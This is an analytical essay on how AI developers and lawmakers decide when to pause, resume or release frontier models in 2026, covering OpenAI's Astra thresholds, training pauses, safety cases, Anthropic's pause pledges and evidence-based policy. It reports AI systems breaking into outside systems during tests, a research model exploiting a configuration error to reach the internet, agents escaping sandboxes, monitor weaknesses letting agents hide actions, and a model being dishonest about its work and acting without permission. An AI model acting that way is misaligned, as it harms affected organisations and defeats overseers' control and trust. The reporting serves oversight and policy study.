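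On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical level. Its tests had not yet shown that Astra had these capabilities, but OpenAI began to act as if it did. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring all of Astra's tool use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

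A "cannot rule out" rule reverses the usual burden of proof, so the people who want to proceed have to show that a model isn't dangerous. One good reason for this is that a model that fails to carry out an attack in testing may still be capable of one, because the testers may have given it the wrong tools. OpenAI had already taken this approach to lower levels of risk. Coulton (2025) reports in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg article, that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk.

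The rule also makes sense when unnecessary safeguards cause a much smaller loss than missing ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using the safeguards causes a loss of 1 and going without them causes a loss of 20 if the model is dangerous. The safeguards are then worth using whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, so a team that is 90% sure its model is harmless should still use them.

Evaluators can never completely rule out a capability, so they have to decide how unlikely it must be before they treat it as ruled out. The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't set that threshold, so two careful teams could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the rule applied.

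In this case, OpenAI closed the gap in 25 days. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of its ability to exploit known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. The restrictions of 7 August had therefore been a response to a real capability.

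OpenAI could find this out because experts can test hacking without causing a disaster, by letting a model attack a browser on their own computer. They can't let a model try to cause human extinction, so a company that couldn't rule out that ability might never settle the question with a direct test.

### Was Astra safe enough to release?

Once OpenAI had shown that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, it had to show that the safeguards worked. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are often similar and tend to fail together, which lowers that figure. OpenAI also used separate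 software to detect misuse and watched high-risk accounts more closely.

The company also checked whether Astra would break rules without being asked to. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reused the hardest tasks from that test, giving models a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's true rate could still be above zero. If a model made no attempt in 100 tests, for example, its true rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

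The evidence that Astra was dangerous was thus stronger than the evidence that it was safe, because one working attack was enough to show that it could attack, and no number of tests without an attack could rule that out. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released the model as GPT-6 Astra, initially limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Like the contained technology in the comparison of decision rules, this limited release gave up some of the benefit to reduce the possible harm. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether its own product met the conditions for release.

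### Who decides when a pause ends?

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its actions) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was holding back its largest planned training run for longer, until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

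OpenAI also introduced a much more precise stopping rule for individual alarms. If its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, so OpenAI can measure part of the burden of this precaution.

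OpenAI's condition for ending its September pause was much vaguer. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Routes that are difficult to exploit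 or easy to detect may still exist, and finding many flaws gives some reason to suspect that there are more.

Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had good reason to be confident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

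OpenAI could have listed the tests its systems had to pass before training resumed and let somebody else confirm the results. A company that promises only to wait until it feels confident can meet that condition by changing its mind. A fixed date would not have been better, since OpenAI might have had to resume training with a problem it knew about.

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines that would make such decisions more formal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already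 write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power plants. OpenAI called safety cases for AI an aspiration, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as their capabilities grow.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes how a review would work. Someone from another team would look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. The reviewers would include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each would have a veto. If staff didn't respond to a priority alarm in time, training would stop automatically. OpenAI would also need a plan for stopping all affected training if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermined the safety case.

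This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to train the model, as a strong precautionary principle would. The dissenting report is a practical response to the possibility that a safety argument is wrong, a possibility Ord and colleagues emphasised for particle colliders. But all the reviewers described there work for the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

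OpenAI had an easier decision with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it chose not to release in September. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without permission. The evidence clearly favored holding the model back, and OpenAI would lose relatively little by waiting, since it hoped to use the same underlying model for later versions.

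### What happens to promises under competition?

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When its rival OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

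A serious argument for dropping the pledge is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careful one loses money and influence while the danger stays much the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive makes a related argument that a company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly if it is ahead. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

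The exception, however, makes the promise to pause ineffective in a close race, when people most need it. If two developers are almost level and each will pause only if it has a significant lead, neither will pause, even if both lack adequate safeguards. OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

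Munthe recommended fixing stopping points in advance, but Anthropic's revision shows that people can find reasons to change them later. A company's promise to itself is hard to enforce. It may still help, because if a written rule changes, employees and journalists can at least see what the company has given up and ask it to explain.

Despite competition, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company said it would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and protect its models better against theft. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei called the delays costly and said no particular safety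 problem had prompted the later start.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose. One might have expected investors to object, because Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier. A single day's share price is weak evidence because many things can move it, but the rise counts a little against the claim that financial markets make any delay impossible.

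Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. This puts the burden of proof on people who think safe development is impossible. Because the company hasn't said what evidence would convince it, outsiders can't hold it to that promise.

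The commitments that survived in 2026 mostly concerned particular safeguards, and the delays lasted from 11 days to several weeks. OpenAI acted on a threshold it had written years earlier, even though doing so delayed its work. But the events of 2026 don't show what either company would do if a safeguard took five years to develop, or if it had to give up a model permanently. OpenAI's two training pauses also followed visible failures that did limited damage, and nobody can rely on a similar warning before an extinction.

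Both companies now want rules that would bind their rivals too. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for ways to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. Writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators who work inside companies, and would limit how quickly AI systems can improve their successors. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They could check whether a company had met its own conditions for resuming, which outsiders could not do in October.

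Under a shared rule, labs could no longer justify continuing on the grounds that a rival might not stop, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing a safety check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI has also suggested that international standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", though it may be harder to agree on those definitions than on the need for them.

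### How much evidence should lawmakers demand?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes lawmakers' problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Lawmakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but people may suffer serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

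One of the two mistakes is sometimes harder to correct than the other. A government can repeal a rule that makes companies report accidents, but nobody can recall a powerful model after people all over the world have downloaded it. Lawmakers who expect to learn more therefore have some reason to start with measures they can easily undo, which is the same argument Arrow and Fisher made for preserving a natural area. The argument is weaker for large restrictions, which may do lasting damage to useful research even if a later government lifts them.

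Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of evidence can distort policy. AI companies control much of the information about their systems and can choose what to disclose. Harms that have happened before or can be readily measured are also easier to study. Lawmakers who act only on well-documented harms will therefore systematically neglect those that are new, hard to measure or undisclosed. The paper compares calls for more evidence about AI with the way tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

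The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it isn't evidence that a particular AI risk is real. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous cases because the warnings about them were right, while warnings about overpopulation in the same period turned out to be exaggerated. There were also many studies of smokers by the mid-1960s, whereas there are no past extinctions caused by AI to study.

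The events of 2026 support the point about disclosure more directly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of them. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, and Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic did not find out that its Claude models had broken into three organisations until it reviewed 141,000 test runs. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Anyone judging the risk from public reports in June would have lacked most of this information.

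Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first make it easier to find and study AI risks. Their 15 proposed goals include registering models, reporting incidents, allowing independent assessments, and protecting whistleblowers. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that policy should produce evidence as well as respond to it. They want governments to encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal retaliation.

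These proposals avoid much of the dilemma because people who disagree about the size of the risk can all support them, including sceptics who expect the reports to show that the danger is small. But lawmakers should say in advance which results would lead them to tighten or relax the rules. Otherwise, collecting evidence can become a way of putting off a decision. More reporting would mostly reveal harms that have already begun. It could show that AI agents break into computers more often than people thought, but it can't directly measure the chance that a much more capable system would kill everyone.

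Narayanan, who co-wrote the *Science* article, and Kapoor propose a different emphasis in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue for resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it, whatever happens. Better-protected software would help against human hackers as well as AI, and faster detection of new diseases would help in a natural pandemic as well as after an attack. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this creates single points of failure.

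Resilience is attractive for the same reason as robust choice. OpenAI's plan to give security specialists access to Astra's advanced abilities, so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them, is partly a resilience measure. The approach works less well when people can't survive the first failure, because recovery requires survivors. To prevent extinction, resilience has to stop a smaller disaster from growing into one that kills everyone. It might do that for a pathogen that spreads over several months. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI system could defeat every defence at once will find it much less reassuring, though Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that she has no good evidence for such a system.

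### Does the person deciding understand the evidence?

A company can collect a lot of evidence and still leave the decision to someone who doesn't understand the evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this is becoming more likely because developers have less time to examine each system, and AI tools can now write a safety case that looks coherent even if nobody at the company fully understands it. A document can also look coherent because its writers left out awkward facts or dissenting views.

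Under one proposal, the person responsible for a decision would write a statement defending the claim that she understands enough to make it. She would have to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why she is choosing it over the alternatives. For each of these, she should be able to reason through the argument, explain it in her own words, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it and revise it. She could rely on experts for some parts, but she would have to say which parts and why she trusts those experts.

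She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand and asks whether her decision depends on each item. If it doesn't, she can record the gap and move on. If it does, she has to close the gap, justify relying on somebody who understands the matter, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide yet. This puts Munthe's definition of a knowledge gap into practice, since it counts only missing facts that are relevant to the decision. She can stop investigating once no remaining gap would affect her choice.

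Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In the first, a fictional robotics company had to decide whether to let an AI agent write software for robots that work beside people. The agent might secretly pursue its own goals. Members of the research team took on different roles to analyse the case. The second case was the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the stakes and uncertainty are much higher.

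The team found that they could apply the method to both cases. Trying to justify their understanding led them to revise the decision, the system and the safety argument. They thought a safety case for the AI model itself would help the robotics company, but found that developers don't currently make these available to customers. When direct measurements are impossible, as they are for a superintelligent AI, they think people can still check whether theoretical arguments are well supported. They add that it could be useful to know that we can't understand such a system.

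These results show that people can use the method, at least when they designed it and chose the cases, but not that it leads to better decisions. The team worked out how to test a decision-maker's understanding but had not yet tested anyone, so nobody knows whether an executive with a release date approaching would pass, or would delay the release if she failed.
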